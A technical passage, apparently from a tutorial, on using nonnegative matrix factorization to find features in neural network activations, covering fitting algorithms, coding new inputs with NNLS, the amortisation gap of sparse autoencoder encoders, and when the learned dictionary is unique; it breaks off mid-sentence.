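The table compares one update of all the codes in the three-row example, starting from the error of 7.5. All four methods need the products ADᵀ and DDᵀ, so the last column lists only the additional work.

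| Method | Error after one update of the codes | Additional work |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 3.48 | about 2nk² operations |
| Projected gradient, step 1/4.25 | 3.48 | about 2nk² operations per step, plus any search for a step size |
| HALS | 2.97 | about 2nk² operations |
| Alternating NNLS | 1.64 | n exact solutions |

The exact solution gives the lowest error for the current dictionary, but the dictionary is about to change, so some of that precision is wasted. Finding the exact solution can also take a lot of computation. *A Multilevel Approach For Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2010) gives an upper bound of 2 to the power k rounds for an active-set method, though typical problems should need far fewer.

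Gillis and Glineur compared the methods on four collections of face images, with 30 or 60 features and 50 random starts each. HALS reduced the error fastest, followed by alternating NNLS, projected gradient and multiplicative updates. On six text collections, in which more than 98% of the entries were zero, HALS again found the best solutions, but alternating NNLS no longer did better than projected gradient or multiplicative updates. *PL-NMF* (2019) cites other research in which a fast version of HALS was also quicker than alternating NNLS on two text collections.

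These experiments ran in MATLAB on a processor from the 2000s, so the speeds don't carry over directly to a modern graphics card. HALS has to loop over the features, and Gillis and Glineur found its updates noticeably slower in MATLAB than expected from the number of operations. Multiplicative updates consist almost entirely of large matrix products, which graphics cards compute efficiently.

HALS also has the better convergence guarantee. Its limits are stationary points as long as no feature or column of codes becomes entirely zero. Gillis and Glineur reset such a feature or column to a tiny positive value.

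### Starting points, restarts and stopping

Random starts usually draw every entry of Z and D uniformly between 0 and 1. *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2009) warns that HALS is sensitive to the overall scale of these entries. If the codes in the three-row example start at 10 instead of 1, the second feature alone exceeds the data, and the first HALS update sets the first feature's coefficient to zero in all three rows. The first feature is then unused, and updating it in the dictionary would require dividing by zero. Gillis and Glineur avoid this by multiplying the starting reconstruction by the constant that brings it closest to A.

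An alternative is to start from the singular value decomposition (SVD), the calculation behind PCA. It writes A as a sum of terms, each pairing a pattern over inputs with a pattern over neurons. The first pair can always be non-negative, but later pairs usually have mixed signs. In the three-row example, the second pair is

inputs: (0.58, −0.79, −0.21), neurons: (0.58, −0.21, −0.79)

The standard SVD-based initialisation, NNDSVD, splits each pair of singular vectors into its positive and negative halves and keeps the larger one, with its signs made positive. The negative halves also describe positive activity, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Here NNDSVD keeps the negative halves, which gives a second feature proportional to (0, 0.21, 0.79) that the first input doesn't use. The zero in this feature and the zero in the first input's code are both correct for this data.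 But NNDSVD can produce wrong zeros, and multiplicative updates can't change them, so these updates need a version of NNDSVD that replaces the zeros with small positive values.

Langville, Meyer and colleagues (2014) stress in *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that many NMF algorithms are sensitive to their starting values. The usual precaution is to run the algorithm from several random starts, perhaps with one NNDSVD start, and keep the result with the lowest error. This reduces the risk of a poor fit, but the result with the lowest error doesn't necessarily have the most interpretable features.

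A fit can stop after a fixed number of passes, or when the error falls by less than, say, 0.01% in a pass. The second rule can stop a fit that is still improving slowly. *Randomized Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) recommends checking the projected gradient instead. This is the slope of the error, ignoring positive slopes at entries that are already zero, because those entries can't be lowered further. It is zero exactly at a stationary point, so a fit can stop when it has shrunk to a small fraction of its initial size.

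Stopping early may affect the features more than one would expect from the error. *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Lu, Monsoor and colleagues, 2026) compared the features that different algorithms found on the same data. The features matched closely only when the algorithms had fully converged, and far fewer matched when the error was even slightly higher.

### Approaching from outside

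All the algorithms so far keep Z and D non-negative from start to finish. Lu and colleagues argue that this slows them down and propose to enforce the constraint last. Their method, eNMF, first uses the SVD to find the best reconstruction that k features can achieve when negative entries are allowed. It then rotates the features and codes together, searching for the rotation that gives the fewest and smallest negative entries. Rotation doesn't change the product ZD, so the error stays at its minimum throughout the search.

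The three-row example shows how this can work. After splitting the scale evenly between codes and features, the SVD gives

(1.26, 1.72, 0.46) and (0.65, −0.24, −0.89)

Rotating by about 27 degrees and flipping one sign turns these into (1.41, 1.41, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which are the true features up to length. The same transformation makes all the codes non-negative. No set of two features can have a lower error, so this is a global optimum and the algorithm can stop.

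Usually no rotation removes every negative entry, so eNMF then raises the remaining ones while adjusting the other entries to limit the increase in reconstruction error. It finishes with HALS.

Lu and colleagues tested eNMF on two kinds of synthetic data and three real datasets: counts of words and verbs, spectrograms of spoken digits, and photographs of a face under different lighting. They compared it with the best run from each of nine other algorithms, each started in nine ways. They ran every algorithm for the same time in one comparison, and in the other measured how long each took to match eNMF's error.

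On the real data, eNMF reached its final error in 13% to 27% less time than the fastest competitor. HALS took 35% to 62% longer than eNMF. Given equal time, eNMF's error was up to about 8% lower than the best competitor's. The speed-ups were much larger, often more than tenfold, on dense synthetic data on which a rotation alone solved the problem. The competitors reached similar errors if they ran long enough, which sometimes took days.

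None of the datasets contained neural activations, so it's unclear how much eNMF would help with them. Its advantage should be largest when a rotation brings the SVD close to a non-negative solution. Researchers could check this with little compute on a sample of activations before switching from HALS.

### Memory and arithmetic

One pass of multiplicative updates or HALS, covering both Z and D, takes about

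4ndk + 4(n + d)k² operations

as follows from Gillis and Glineur's counts. The first term comes from the products ADᵀ and ZᵀA, which involve the whole activation matrix. The table applies the formula to three sizes of problem, storing each number in 4 bytes.

| Inputs (n) | Neurons (d) | Features (k) | Memory for A | Memory for Z | Memory for D | Operations per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
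| 19,600 | 512 | 20 | 40 MB | 1.6 MB | 0.04 MB | 0.8 billion |
| 1 million | 512 | 100 | 2 GB | 400 MB | 0.2 MB | 245 billion |
| 100 million | 4,096 | 1,000 | 1.6 TB | 400 GB | 16 MB | 2,040 trillion |

At a sustained speed of one trillion operations per second, 200 passes over the middle problem take about 50 seconds. One pass over the largest problem takes 34 minutes, excluding the time to read 1.6 TB of activations from disk.

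Computing ZDDᵀ as Z(DDᵀ) requires only a k × k intermediate matrix, whereas computing it as (ZD)Dᵀ first builds a reconstruction as large as A.

Gillis and Glineur save further time by reusing the matrix products that take longest to compute. ADᵀ and DDᵀ don't depend on Z, so the algorithm can compute them once and update Z several times. In the middle problem, the first update of the codes takes about six times as much computation as each further one. For the dictionary the ratio is nearly 12,000, because D is so small compared with A. They also stop repeating an update once a repetition changes the matrix by less than a tenth as much as the first one did, since thousands of repetitions would be pointless. The resulting version of HALS was by far the fastest method on the face images, but it made little difference on the text.

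### When the activations don't fit in memory

The simplest solution is to fit the dictionary on a sample. Neighbouring positions in an image often have similar activations, so it is better to take a few positions from many images than all positions from a few. Ten positions from each of 10,000 images give 100,000 rows, about as many as all 196 positions from 510 images, but with far more variety. The drawback is that the sample contains few examples of rare features. A pattern that occurs at one position in 10,000 will appear only about ten times.

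A dictionary can also learn from all the activations without storing them together. Expanding the squared error shows why:

‖A − ZD‖² = ‖A‖² − 2 · (sum of the entries of ZᵀA times those of D) + (sum of the entries of ZᵀZ times those of DDᵀ)

Once the codes are known, the dictionary update needs only ZᵀA (k × d) and ZᵀZ (k × k), which are both sums over inputs. An algorithm can therefore read a batch of activations, compute its codes, add the batch's contribution to the two sums and discard the batch. For the largest problem in the table, the sums take 20 MB, and a batch of 10,000 inputs takes 164 MB.

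The same sums let machines divide the work, with each handling its own inputs. *A High-Performance Parallel Algorithm for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2015) organises the updates around these products.

An algorithm that waits for a full pass before updating the dictionary still has to read 1.6 TB for every update. The online method that Mairal, Bach, Ponce and Sapiro published in 2010 updates the dictionary after every batch, which amounts to 10,000 updates in one pass over 100 million inputs. For each batch, it

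1. computes the codes with the current dictionary;
2. adds the batch's ZᵀZ and ZᵀA to the running sums;
3. improves each feature in turn by coordinate descent, using only those sums, and shortens any feature whose length exceeds 1.

For NMF, the third step also replaces negative entries with zero. Giving older batches less weight in the sums reduces the influence of codes computed early in training, when the dictionary was poor. The batches should be random samples of the data, because a batch from a single class would pull the dictionary towards that class.

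### From recorded activations to a saved dictionary

The following procedure suits a ReLU layer and squared error.

1. **Split the inputs.** Set aside about 10% of the images or documents for testing. Split by whole image or document, because positions from the same one are too similar to provide an independent test.
2. **Record the activations.** Run the network on both sets and store the layer's outputs in one row per input. Keep a list of where each row came from, and check that there are no negative values.
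3. **Prepare the rows.** Shuffle them, draw a sample if there are too many, and apply any rescaling. Save the scaling factors, since new activations will need the same treatment.
4. **Choose the settings.** Fix the number of features k and any sparsity penalty. Trying several values of k is usually necessary.
5. **Choose the starting points.** Use NNDSVD and about five random starts, scaled to match the data.
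6. **Fit each start.** Run HALS, or the online method for data that doesn't fit in memory, until the projected gradient falls to a small fraction of its initial size. Record whether the fit converged or ran out of time.
7. **Compare the runs.** Keep the dictionary with the lowest training error, but save the others to see which features recur.
8. **Clean up the dictionary.** Remove features that no input uses. Scale the rest to length 1 and multiply their coefficients by the old lengths.
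9. **Check the error on held-out inputs.** Keep D fixed, solve for the codes of the test inputs, and compute ‖A − ZD‖² / ‖A‖². Do the same for the training inputs with the same solver. A much higher error on the test inputs suggests that the dictionary fits peculiarities of the training sample, in which case more data or fewer features may help.
10. **Save everything needed to use the dictionary again.** Besides D, this includes the network and layer, the scaling factors, k, the penalty, the random seed and both errors.

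## How is a new input coded once the dictionary is fixed?

Researchers often want to apply a saved dictionary to inputs that weren't in the training data, for instance to see which features appear in a photograph the network misclassified. The dictionary D stays fixed, and only the new input's code is unknown.

### One small problem for each input

Let x be the activations of one input, a row of d numbers. Its code z is the row of k numbers that solves

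minimise ½‖x − zD‖² + λ · (z_1 + … + z_k), with every z_j ≥ 0

With λ = 0 this is non-negative least squares (NNLS), the same problem that comes up for the codes during joint fitting. A positive λ adds an L1 penalty. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues fit the dictionary to image crops and then code whole images with NNLS.

This problem is convex, so random restarts are unnecessary. Each input is a separate problem, as is each position in a convolutional layer, so a 14 × 14 grid gives 196 problems.

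Because the solver codes each position separately, a heat map of a dog's head can have holes in it. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, criticise sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this, and the criticism applies equally to NNLS. They split each code into a smooth part and a local part, and penalise differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring positions. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, this gave features that matched annotated objects better for all four types of SAE they tried, but the reconstruction was worse.

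### Why simple shortcuts give the wrong code

The part of the squared error that depends on z is

½ zDDᵀzᵀ − xDᵀzᵀ

The row xDᵀ holds the dot product of the input with each feature, and DDᵀ holds the dot products between features. If the features were all perpendicular, each coefficient would be the input's dot product with that feature minus λ, all divided by the feature's squared length, or zero if that is negative. Overlapping features account for some of the same activity, so their coefficients depend on each other.

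The dictionary from the earlier example contains d₁ = (1, 1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1, 1), and the new input is x = (3, 1, 0).

| Method | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products | (4, 1) | (4, 5, 1) | 18 |
| Least squares, negatives allowed | (7/3, −2/3) | (7/3, 5/3, −2/3) | 4/3 |
| Least squares, negatives then set to zero | (7/3, 0) | (7/3, 7/3, 0) | 20/9 ≈ 2.22 |
| NNLS | (2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | 2 |

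The dot products count the activity on neuron 2 twice, once for each feature. Ordinary least squares avoids this, but it gives d₂ a negative coefficient to cancel some of what d₁ adds to neuron 2. The coefficient of d₁ can be as large as 7/3 only because of this cancellation. Setting the negative coefficient to zero removes the cancellation and leaves the coefficient of d₁ too large. NNLS sets the coefficient of d₂ to zero and also reduces that of d₁ to 2.

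### How to check a code

The slope of the objective with respect to coefficient j is

g_j = (zDDᵀ)_j − (xDᵀ)_j + λ

A code is optimal exactly when three conditions hold for every feature:

- z_j ≥ 0
- g_j ≥ 0
- z_j · g_j = 0

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. They apply the earlier definition of a stationary point to a single code, so a feature in use must have a slope of zero.

As *Matrix-wise ℓ0-constrained Sparse Nonnegative Least Squares* (2020) points out, the conditions are both necessary and sufficient because the problem is convex. Sufficiency takes one line. Write f for the objective and w for any other non-negative code. Then

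f(w) ≥ f(z) + g·(w − z) = f(z) + g·w ≥ f(z)

The first step is convexity, the second uses g·z = 0, and the third holds because g and w have no negative entries.

For the code (2, 0), the slopes are (4, 2) − (4, 1) = (0, 1), so it passes. For the clipped code (7/3, 0), the slopes are (2/3, 4/3). This code fails because the first feature is in use but its slope isn't zero. The check takes little computation and is worth running on a few codes from any solver.

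### When more than one code fits

Without a penalty, the best reconstruction is always unique, because it is the point of the dictionary's cone closest to x. The code behind it is also unique if the features are linearly independent, meaning that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. In that case there is even a formula for the code, once we know which features are in use. If D_S contains only those features, their coefficients are

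z_S = (xD_Sᵀ − λ·1)(D_S D_Sᵀ)⁻¹

where 1 is a row of ones. *Perfect Recovery Conditions For Non-Negative Sparse Modeling* (2015) derives an equivalent expression. The penalty subtracts λ from each dot product before the least-squares step, so in the example λ = 0.5 gives (4 − 0.5)/2 = 1.75 for d₁. The hard part is finding the right set of features.

An overcomplete dictionary can't be linearly independent, so an input can have more than one exact code. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three features, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The codes (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) both reconstruct the input (2, 1) exactly, as does any weighted average of the two. Only the first uses the second feature, so which features the input appears to contain depends on the solver. The input (2, 0) has only one code, (2, 0, 0), because it lies on the edge of the cone formed by non-negative combinations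 of the features.

*Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (2012) shows that if every set of d features is linearly independent, the code is unique whenever the reconstruction lies on the boundary of the cone. The closest point to an input outside the cone is always on the boundary, so only inputs that the dictionary reconstructs perfectly can have ambiguous codes. Sparse dictionaries can break this independence condition, because three features that use only the same two neurons are always linearly dependent.

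A small L1 penalty often breaks ties. With λ = 0.1, the input (2, 1) has only one code, (0.9, 1, 0). The penalty can't break this tie if each feature's entries sum to 1, for the reason given earlier.

Sparsity alone can also guarantee uniqueness, but only if few enough features are active. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) shows that all inputs that are exact sums of at most K features have unique non-negative codes if and only if each way of combining features to get zero uses at least K + 1 positive and K + 1 negative weights. The three features above fail even for K = 1, because (1, 0) − (1, 1) + (0, 1) = 0 has only one negative weight. The guarantee requires at least 2K + 1 neurons, so with 512 neurons it covers at most 255 active features.

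### Solving for the code

The fitting algorithms from the previous section all work with D frozen, and they now need to compute DDᵀ only once for all inputs.

**Active set.** Lawson and Hanson published the classic NNLS algorithm in 1974. Without a penalty, it goes as follows:

1. Start with a code of zeros and no features in use.
2. Compute the dot product of each unused feature with the residual x − zD. Stop if none is positive.
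3. Start using the feature with the largest dot product, and solve ordinary least squares for all the features in use.
4. If a coefficient comes out negative, move from the old code towards the new one only until the first coefficient reaches zero. Drop that feature and solve again. Once no coefficient is negative, return to step 2.

In the example, the first dot products are (4, 1), so the algorithm picks d₁ and gives it a coefficient of 4/2 = 2. The residual is then (1, −1, 0). Its dot product with d₂ is −1, so the algorithm stops with coefficients (2, 0). The answer is exact apart from rounding, but solving repeated least-squares problems makes the method slow when many features are in use.

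Starting from zero, coordinate descent sets the first coefficient to 4/2 = 2 and the second to max(0, (1 − 2)/2) = 0, so one pass is enough. Updating d₂ first would have required a second pass.

**Multiplicative updates** again need a positive starting point, so the table below starts them from (1, 1).

**Projected gradient** repeats this step:

z ← max(0, z − η(zDDᵀ − xDᵀ + λ))

The largest eigenvalue of DDᵀ is 3 in the example, so η = 1/3 is a safe step size.

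| Pass | Coordinate descent, from (0, 0) | Multiplicative, from (1, 1) | Projected gradient, from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1.33, 0.33) | (4/3, 1/3) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (1.78, 0.17) | (5/3, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (1.91, 0.08) | (17/9, 0) |

After the second pass, each projected gradient step cuts the remaining distance to 2 by a factor of three. The multiplicative method roughly halves the unwanted second coefficient with each update, so anyone counting active features must treat coefficients below some chosen threshold as zero.

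Exact coding can take little computation when the dictionary is small. With 512 neurons and 20 features, computing xDᵀ takes about 20,000 operations, and each pass after that takes about 800. Fifty passes bring the total to roughly 60,000, three times as many as the dot products alone. This advantage disappears for very large dictionaries, because DDᵀ has k² entries for k features.

### One step of the solver is an SAE encoder

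If projected gradient starts from zero, the term zDDᵀ vanishes and the first step is

z = max(0, η·xDᵀ − ηλ) = ReLU(xW + b), with W = ηDᵀ and every entry of b equal to −ηλ

This step is a linear map followed by a ReLU, which is the standard form of an SAE encoder. An SAE learns W and b from data instead of copying them from the dictionary. Repeating the step with the L1 penalty is called ISTA, and FISTA is a faster variant that uses momentum. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAE encoders as a single learned pass that replaces the repeated steps of ISTA or FISTA. Researchers call this amortised inference because the computation used to train one encoder is spread over all the inputs.

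In the example, the first step gives d₂ a coefficient of 1/3 only because d₂ shares neuron 2 with d₁. The second step removes d₂ because d₁ already explains that neuron's activity. Statisticians call this "explaining away". A single pass can't do this in general, because the evidence for one feature depends on which other features are present.

The exact NNLS solution for this dictionary shows the limitation. The first coefficient is (2x₁ + x₂ − x₃)/3 when both features are in use and (x₁ + x₂)/2 when only d₁ is in use. A ReLU unit has the same slopes wherever its output is positive, so no choice of weights and bias can match both formulas.

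Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a related result for a noisy model in which each feature is either on or off. If a feature is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature, no function of a single weighted sum of the activations gives the exact probability that the first feature is on.

### The amortisation gap

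The amortisation gap is the loss from using one fast encoder for every input instead of solving for each input's best code. Mencattini and colleagues define it for one input as the objective at the encoder's code minus the lowest possible objective with the same dictionary, then average it over a dataset. On this view, an SAE solves the usual sparse coding problem with the extra constraint that every code must be an output of the encoder.

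In the example, the first projected gradient step has a squared error of 10/3, so its gap is 10/3 − 2 = 4/3. Least squares followed by clipping is also a linear map followed by a ReLU, but its gap is only 20/9 − 2 = 2/9. The gap therefore depends heavily on the encoder's weights as well as its form.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that with an overcomplete dictionary, no choice of encoder weights can close the amortisation gap for every sparse code, even when the codes are non-negative. They assume that up to K features can be active at once, with K at least 2, and that the codes are recoverable in principle.

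1. Take k inputs, each containing a different single feature. The correct codes form a k × k matrix with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has rank k.
2. Before the ReLU, the encoder's outputs are a linear function of d activations. Their matrix therefore has rank at most d, which is less than k.
3. The ReLU might seem to help, because the entries off the diagonal could be negative before it and become zero after it.
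4. Now add two of the inputs together. The outputs before the ReLU add up too, so a negative entry from one input would make the other input's active coefficient too small.
5. All the entries off the diagonal must therefore be exactly zero. The matrix then has rank k, which contradicts step 2.

The proof leaves out the encoder's bias, though the paper states that it generalises. The paper also stresses that this is a worst-case result, which shows that some sparse codes must come out wrong, not that most do. Earlier work found that similar encoders can identify the active features with high probability for typical random codes. The proof also does not apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

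Most NMF dictionaries are smaller than the layer, so this proof doesn't cover them. If their features are linearly independent, one linear map gives the correct code of every input inside the cone. The two formulas above show that a gap can still appear outside the cone, where most real activations will be if the dictionary is small.

### How large is the gap in practice?

O'Neill and colleagues first compared encoding methods on synthetic data with 16 known features, 8 neurons and 3 active features per input. They scored the codes by their average correlation with the true ones. With the true dictionary fixed, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and sparse coding, which optimises each code separately, scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the rest. It used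 about as much computation as an MLP with 256 hidden units.

They also tested encoders trained on the true codes with 1,000 features, 200 neurons and 20 active features. The gap between the SAE and the MLPs was slightly larger than in the smaller test, and every MLP overtook the SAE after about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations. These results may not carry over exactly to NMF, because the active coefficients came from a normal distribution and could be negative.

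The results on a real language model were less favourable to iterative coding. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on 406 million tokens, using 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and dictionaries of 16,896 features. The iterative method was the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), run for 100 steps per batch. They scored interpretability by having GPT-4o explain 500 features per method and a second copy use each explanation to predict which examples activated the feature. F1 measures the accuracy of those predictions, and a perfect score is 1. The last column below applies O'Neill and colleagues' operation-count formulas to these sizes, and for LCA it uses the formula for optimising codes with a fixed dictionary.

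| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Active features per token | Median F1 | Operations to code one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 | 52 million |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 | 324 million |
| LCA | 0.070 | 18.6 | about 0.6 | 5.2 billion |

LCA used about 100 times as much compute as the SAE, and its features were no easier to interpret. Its error was higher, but it used about half as many features, counting only coefficients above 0.00001, so the errors aren't directly comparable. O'Neill and colleagues think that poor training explains LCA's weak interpretability score. Each method also learned its own dictionary, so we can't tell from the table how much of any difference comes from the coding step.

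*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) isolates that step better by comparing an SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit on the same dictionary. Matching pursuit chooses features greedily and then refits their coefficients by least squares. With a dictionary whose features each connect to only seven neurons, the two methods agreed on about 82% of the features. Refitting lowered the relative error by 0.024 and made coding 2.6 times slower. With an ordinary dense dictionary, matching pursuit was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

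Better coding also can't make up for a bad dictionary. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on new combinations of familiar features, where an encoder fitted to the old combinations tends to do worse. FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but not with the SAE's dictionary, because many of the learned features pointed in the wrong direction. For a small NMF dictionary, exact coding takes so little computation that there is little reason to accept an amortisation gap, but for a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, it may be better to use the computation to learn better features.

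### Tracing a feature back to pixels

CRAFT averages activations over the image grid, so its codes don't show where a feature is. Fel and colleagues recover the location by computing how each coefficient would change if a pixel changed. By the chain rule, this requires the derivative of the activations with respect to the pixels, which ordinary backpropagation gives, and the derivative of the code with respect to the activations. The latter is harder to compute because the code comes from an optimisation rather than a formula.

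One option is to differentiate through every step of the solver, which takes a lot of memory and computation. CRAFT instead uses the implicit function theorem, applied to the KKT conditions. Without a penalty, and with u standing for the slopes, the optimal code satisfies

zDDᵀ − xDᵀ − u = 0 and z_j · u_j = 0 for every j

Call the left-hand sides F. If the activations change slightly, the code and slopes must change in a way that keeps F at zero. The derivative of (z, u) with respect to x is therefore

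−(∂₁F)⁻¹ ∂₂F

where ∂₁F is the derivative of F with respect to (z, u), and ∂₂F is its derivative with respect to x.

At the solution for (3, 1, 0), the code is (2, 0) and the slopes are (0, 1). The second feature has a positive slope, so its coefficient stays at zero after a small change in the input. The first feature's slope stays at zero, so 2·dz₁ = dx₁ + dx₂. The derivative of the first coefficient is (½, ½, 0). If brightening a pixel raises neuron 1 by 0.3 and neuron 2 by 0.1, the coefficient rises by 0.2. Repeating this for every pixel gives a heat map for the feature.

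Fel and colleagues reject using the dictionary's pseudo-inverse, the matrix behind ordinary least squares, because it ignores the non-negativity constraint. In the example, it would give the derivative (⅔, ⅓, −⅓), whose third entry is non-zero even though neuron 3 doesn't affect the coefficient. It would also give a non-zero derivative for d₂, which the input doesn't use.

In the appendix to *CRAFT* (2022), Fel and colleagues explain that they wrote their own solver because scikit-learn's NMF routine doesn't return the slopes u. The solver uses ADMM, which keeps one copy of the code that fits the data and another that is non-negative, and gradually forces the two to be equal. They compute the required derivatives with conjugate gradient, an iterative method for linear equations that needs only matrix–vector products, so they never have to compute the inverse of ∂₁F. They repeat the calculation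 for each of the 25 features in their dictionaries.

With D fixed, u is zDDᵀ − xDᵀ, so one can also calculate it directly from the output of any fully converged solver. The derivative has kinks where a coefficient and its slope are both zero, because a feature is about to enter or leave the code. Methods that need no derivatives avoid this problem by covering part of the image, solving NNLS again and recording how much each coefficient changes.

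### Common mistakes

**Scaling new activations differently.** Suppose a researcher divided neuron 3's activations by 10 before fitting the dictionary. A new input with raw activations (1, 2, 10) should be rescaled to (1, 2, 1), which has the code (1, 1). Without the rescaling, its code is (0, 6), which omits the first feature.

The code also depends on whether we average over positions before or after coding. For example, activations of (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) at two positions have the codes (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average to (1, 1). If we average the activations first, the code is about (0.83, 0.83). We should therefore average new inputs in the same way, and at the same stage, as the training data.

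A dictionary fitted with an L1 penalty or KL error will generally give different codes if we apply plain NNLS to new inputs instead of keeping the training objective. The scale of λ also varies between papers, because some minimise the squared error and others minimise half of it. λ = 0.5 in this section's formula corresponds to λ = 1 without the factor of ½.

NNLS returns a code for any input, even one the dictionary can't reconstruct well. In the example, the inputs (0, 2.5, 2.5) and (0, 0, 5) both get the code (0, 2.5). The reconstruction is perfect for the first input but misses half of the squared length of the second. Researchers should therefore report the relative error ‖x − zD‖² / ‖x‖² alongside the code.

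Without a penalty, this number lies between 0 and 1 because the residual of the best reconstruction is perpendicular to the reconstruction. For (3, 1, 0) it is 2/10, or 20%. A sensible rule is to distrust the code of any new input whose error is higher than, say, 99% of the errors on held-out inputs.

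## Is the learned dictionary unique, and how many features can it hold?

Two runs of NMF on the same activations can return different dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Before naming a feature "dog's head", a researcher should therefore check whether a dictionary without that feature fits equally well.

### Harmless and real ambiguity

Reordering the features in a dictionary leaves ZD unchanged if the codes are reordered to match. So does rescaling a feature, if its codes are rescaled by the inverse factor. Neither change affects which neurons are active together, so the interpretation stays the same. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) calls a factorisation identifiable if order and scale are the only things that can vary.

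Real ambiguity means different features with the same error. Take just two inputs, (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2):

| Dictionary | Code of (2, 3, 1) | Code of (1, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs exactly. With the first, each input is a mixture of two features, and with the second, each input contains a single feature. Infinitely many dictionaries in between also work, with features (1, 1 + t, t) and (t, 1 + t, 1) for any t between 0 and ½. The cone spanned by the features can widen or narrow here while still containing the data and staying within the positive orthant.

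Adding the inputs (2, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1) removes that room. The cone must now contain both, so it can't be narrower than the wedge between (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). A wider wedge would need negative entries, because (2, 2, 0) is already zero on neuron 3 and (0, 1, 1) is already zero on neuron 1, so only the first dictionary remains.

A short calculation exposes many real ambiguities, even when the fit is only approximate. For any two features,

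z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ = z₁·(d₁ − t·d₂) + (z₂ + t·z₁)·d₂

The right-hand side has a different first feature but the same reconstruction. It is a valid alternative for small t if d₁ is active on every neuron where d₂ is active. Similarly,

z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ = (z₁ − t·z₂)·d₁ + z₂·(d₂ + t·d₁)

is valid for small t if every input that uses feature 2 also uses feature 1. Suppose a collar feature appears only in photographs that also contain the dog's-head feature. A dictionary whose collar feature includes a faint dog's head then fits exactly as well. It's easy to search a fitted factorisation for such nested pairs, and worth doing before interpreting any of the features involved.

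### Conditions for a unique dictionary

Whether the learned dictionary is unique depends heavily on zeros in the data. Donoho and Stodden show that it is not unique when k = d and the data are strictly positive. A dictionary with one feature per neuron reconstructs the data, but so does the same dictionary with a small positive number added to every entry. For example, adding 0.1 to the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (1.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.1), which reconstruct the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) with the codes (0.75, 1.75) and (1.75, 0.75).

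They also give conditions under which the dictionary is unique. Their setting is a collection of images of an object with several parts, such as limbs, each of which can take several positions:

1. Every image is a non-negative sum of patterns, one for each part in its current position.
2. Every pattern has a pixel that no other pattern uses. They call this **separability**.
3. The collection contains every combination of positions.

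They tested the theory on Swimmer, a set of 256 images of a stick figure whose four limbs can each take four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm recovered all 16 limb patterns, but faint copies of the torso contaminated several of them. The torso breaks the conditions because it appears in every image. Each image contains exactly one position of each limb, so attaching the whole torso to all four positions of the left arm, or a quarter of it to each of the 16 limb patterns, still reconstructs every image perfectly.

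The proof compares only dictionaries with linearly independent features, which NMF doesn't require. If each image has two parts and each part has two possible positions, the complete collection is (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Both the four single-pixel features and the four images themselves reconstruct this collection exactly.

Complete sampling is also hard to achieve, since ten parts with four positions each would need over a million images. Later conditions drop this requirement and apply directly to the two factors. They assume that A equals ZD exactly and that k is the rank of A, the smallest number of features that could reconstruct A if negative numbers were allowed. The dictionary is then unique if every feature has a pure input, which contains no other feature, and an anchor neuron, which no other feature uses. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative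 Matrix Factorization* (2022) calls this condition rather strong and says that most datasets don't satisfy it.

Huang and colleagues found a weaker condition in 2014, called **sufficiently scattered**. Treat each input's code as a point in a space with one axis per feature. Non-negative combinations of the codes must include every point z with

z_1 + … + z_k ≥ √(k − 1) · √(z_1² + … + z_k²)

These points form a round cone that touches every face of the positive orthant. A second condition, in the geometric form given by *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), is that the boundary of the codes' cone may touch the round cone only on those faces. With pure inputs, the codes' cone fills the whole orthant and meets both conditions, but it can also meet them without pure inputs. The exact factorisation is unique up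 to order and scale if both the codes and the columns of the dictionary are sufficiently scattered, according to a theorem of Huang and colleagues restated in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024).

With three features, for example, six inputs whose codes are the six orderings of (3, 1, 0) pass, although every input mixes two features. The six orderings of (2, 1, 0) just fail, because the boundary of their cone also touches the round cone at points such as (4, 1, 1), away from the faces. The failure has consequences if the columns of the dictionary are orderings of (2, 1, 0) too. Replace every coefficient z by 2 − z and every dictionary entry d by 2 − d. Each activation becomes

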